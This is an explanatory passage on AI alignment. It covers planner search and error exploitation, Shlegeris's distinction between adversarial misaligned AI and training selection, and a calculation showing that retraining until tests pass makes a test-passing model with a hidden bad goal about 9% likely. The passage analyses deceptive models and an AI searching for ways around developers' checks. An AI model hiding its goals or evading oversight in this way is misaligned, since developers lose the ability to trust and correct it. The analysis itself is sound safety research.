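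Others answer that a planner is part of the agent, not its opponent. They argue that a sensible agent builds on methods that have worked before instead of scoring every conceivable plan. It has no more reason to look for plans that exploit errors in its own judgment than a person has to hire somebody to write the most persuasive bad plan possible. But the agent can choose such a plan without looking for errors, because in a new environment a plan that exploits one looks like an unusually good plan.

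The two sides seem to disagree about how widely the agent will search and how far from its experience. If it considers only 1,000 plans of familiar kinds, the chance of including the terrible one is at most about 0.1%, provided that it is no more common among familiar plans than among plans in general. The planner becomes dangerous as its search widens and moves further from the agent's experience. It also matters whether the agent can check its estimates as it searches. More search generally made KataGo harder to exploit, but KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go. An agent that plans in the real world has to rely on its own predictions of what will happen, which may contain the same errors as its estimates.

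Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. A misaligned AI searches for ways around its developers' checks, so blocking only some of its strategies achieves little. Training, however, is not aimed at producing a dangerous model, so if half of the models it could find are safe, the developers have an even chance of getting a safe one. The risk from training therefore depends on how common dangerous models are among those it could find, and a possible dangerous model does no harm if nobody creates it.

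Shlegeris also accepts worst-case assumptions as a working method. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a system that is secure under that assumption is also secure in easier cases, even though the assumption is rarely true. Someone who makes worst-case assumptions about an agent for this reason is not predicting how its training will turn out.

The argument about training is sound as far as it goes, but it does not make the frequency of bad models low, and developers can raise it without meaning to. Suppose 1% of training runs produce a model that hides a bad goal and passes every test. Of the remaining models, which are harmless but make mistakes, one in ten passes. If the developers keep retraining until a model passes, the chance that it is a bad one is

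$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times0.1}\approx 9\%.$$

Selecting on the tests has made a dangerous model nine times as likely, even though the developers weren't looking for one and the training process wasn't designed to produce one.
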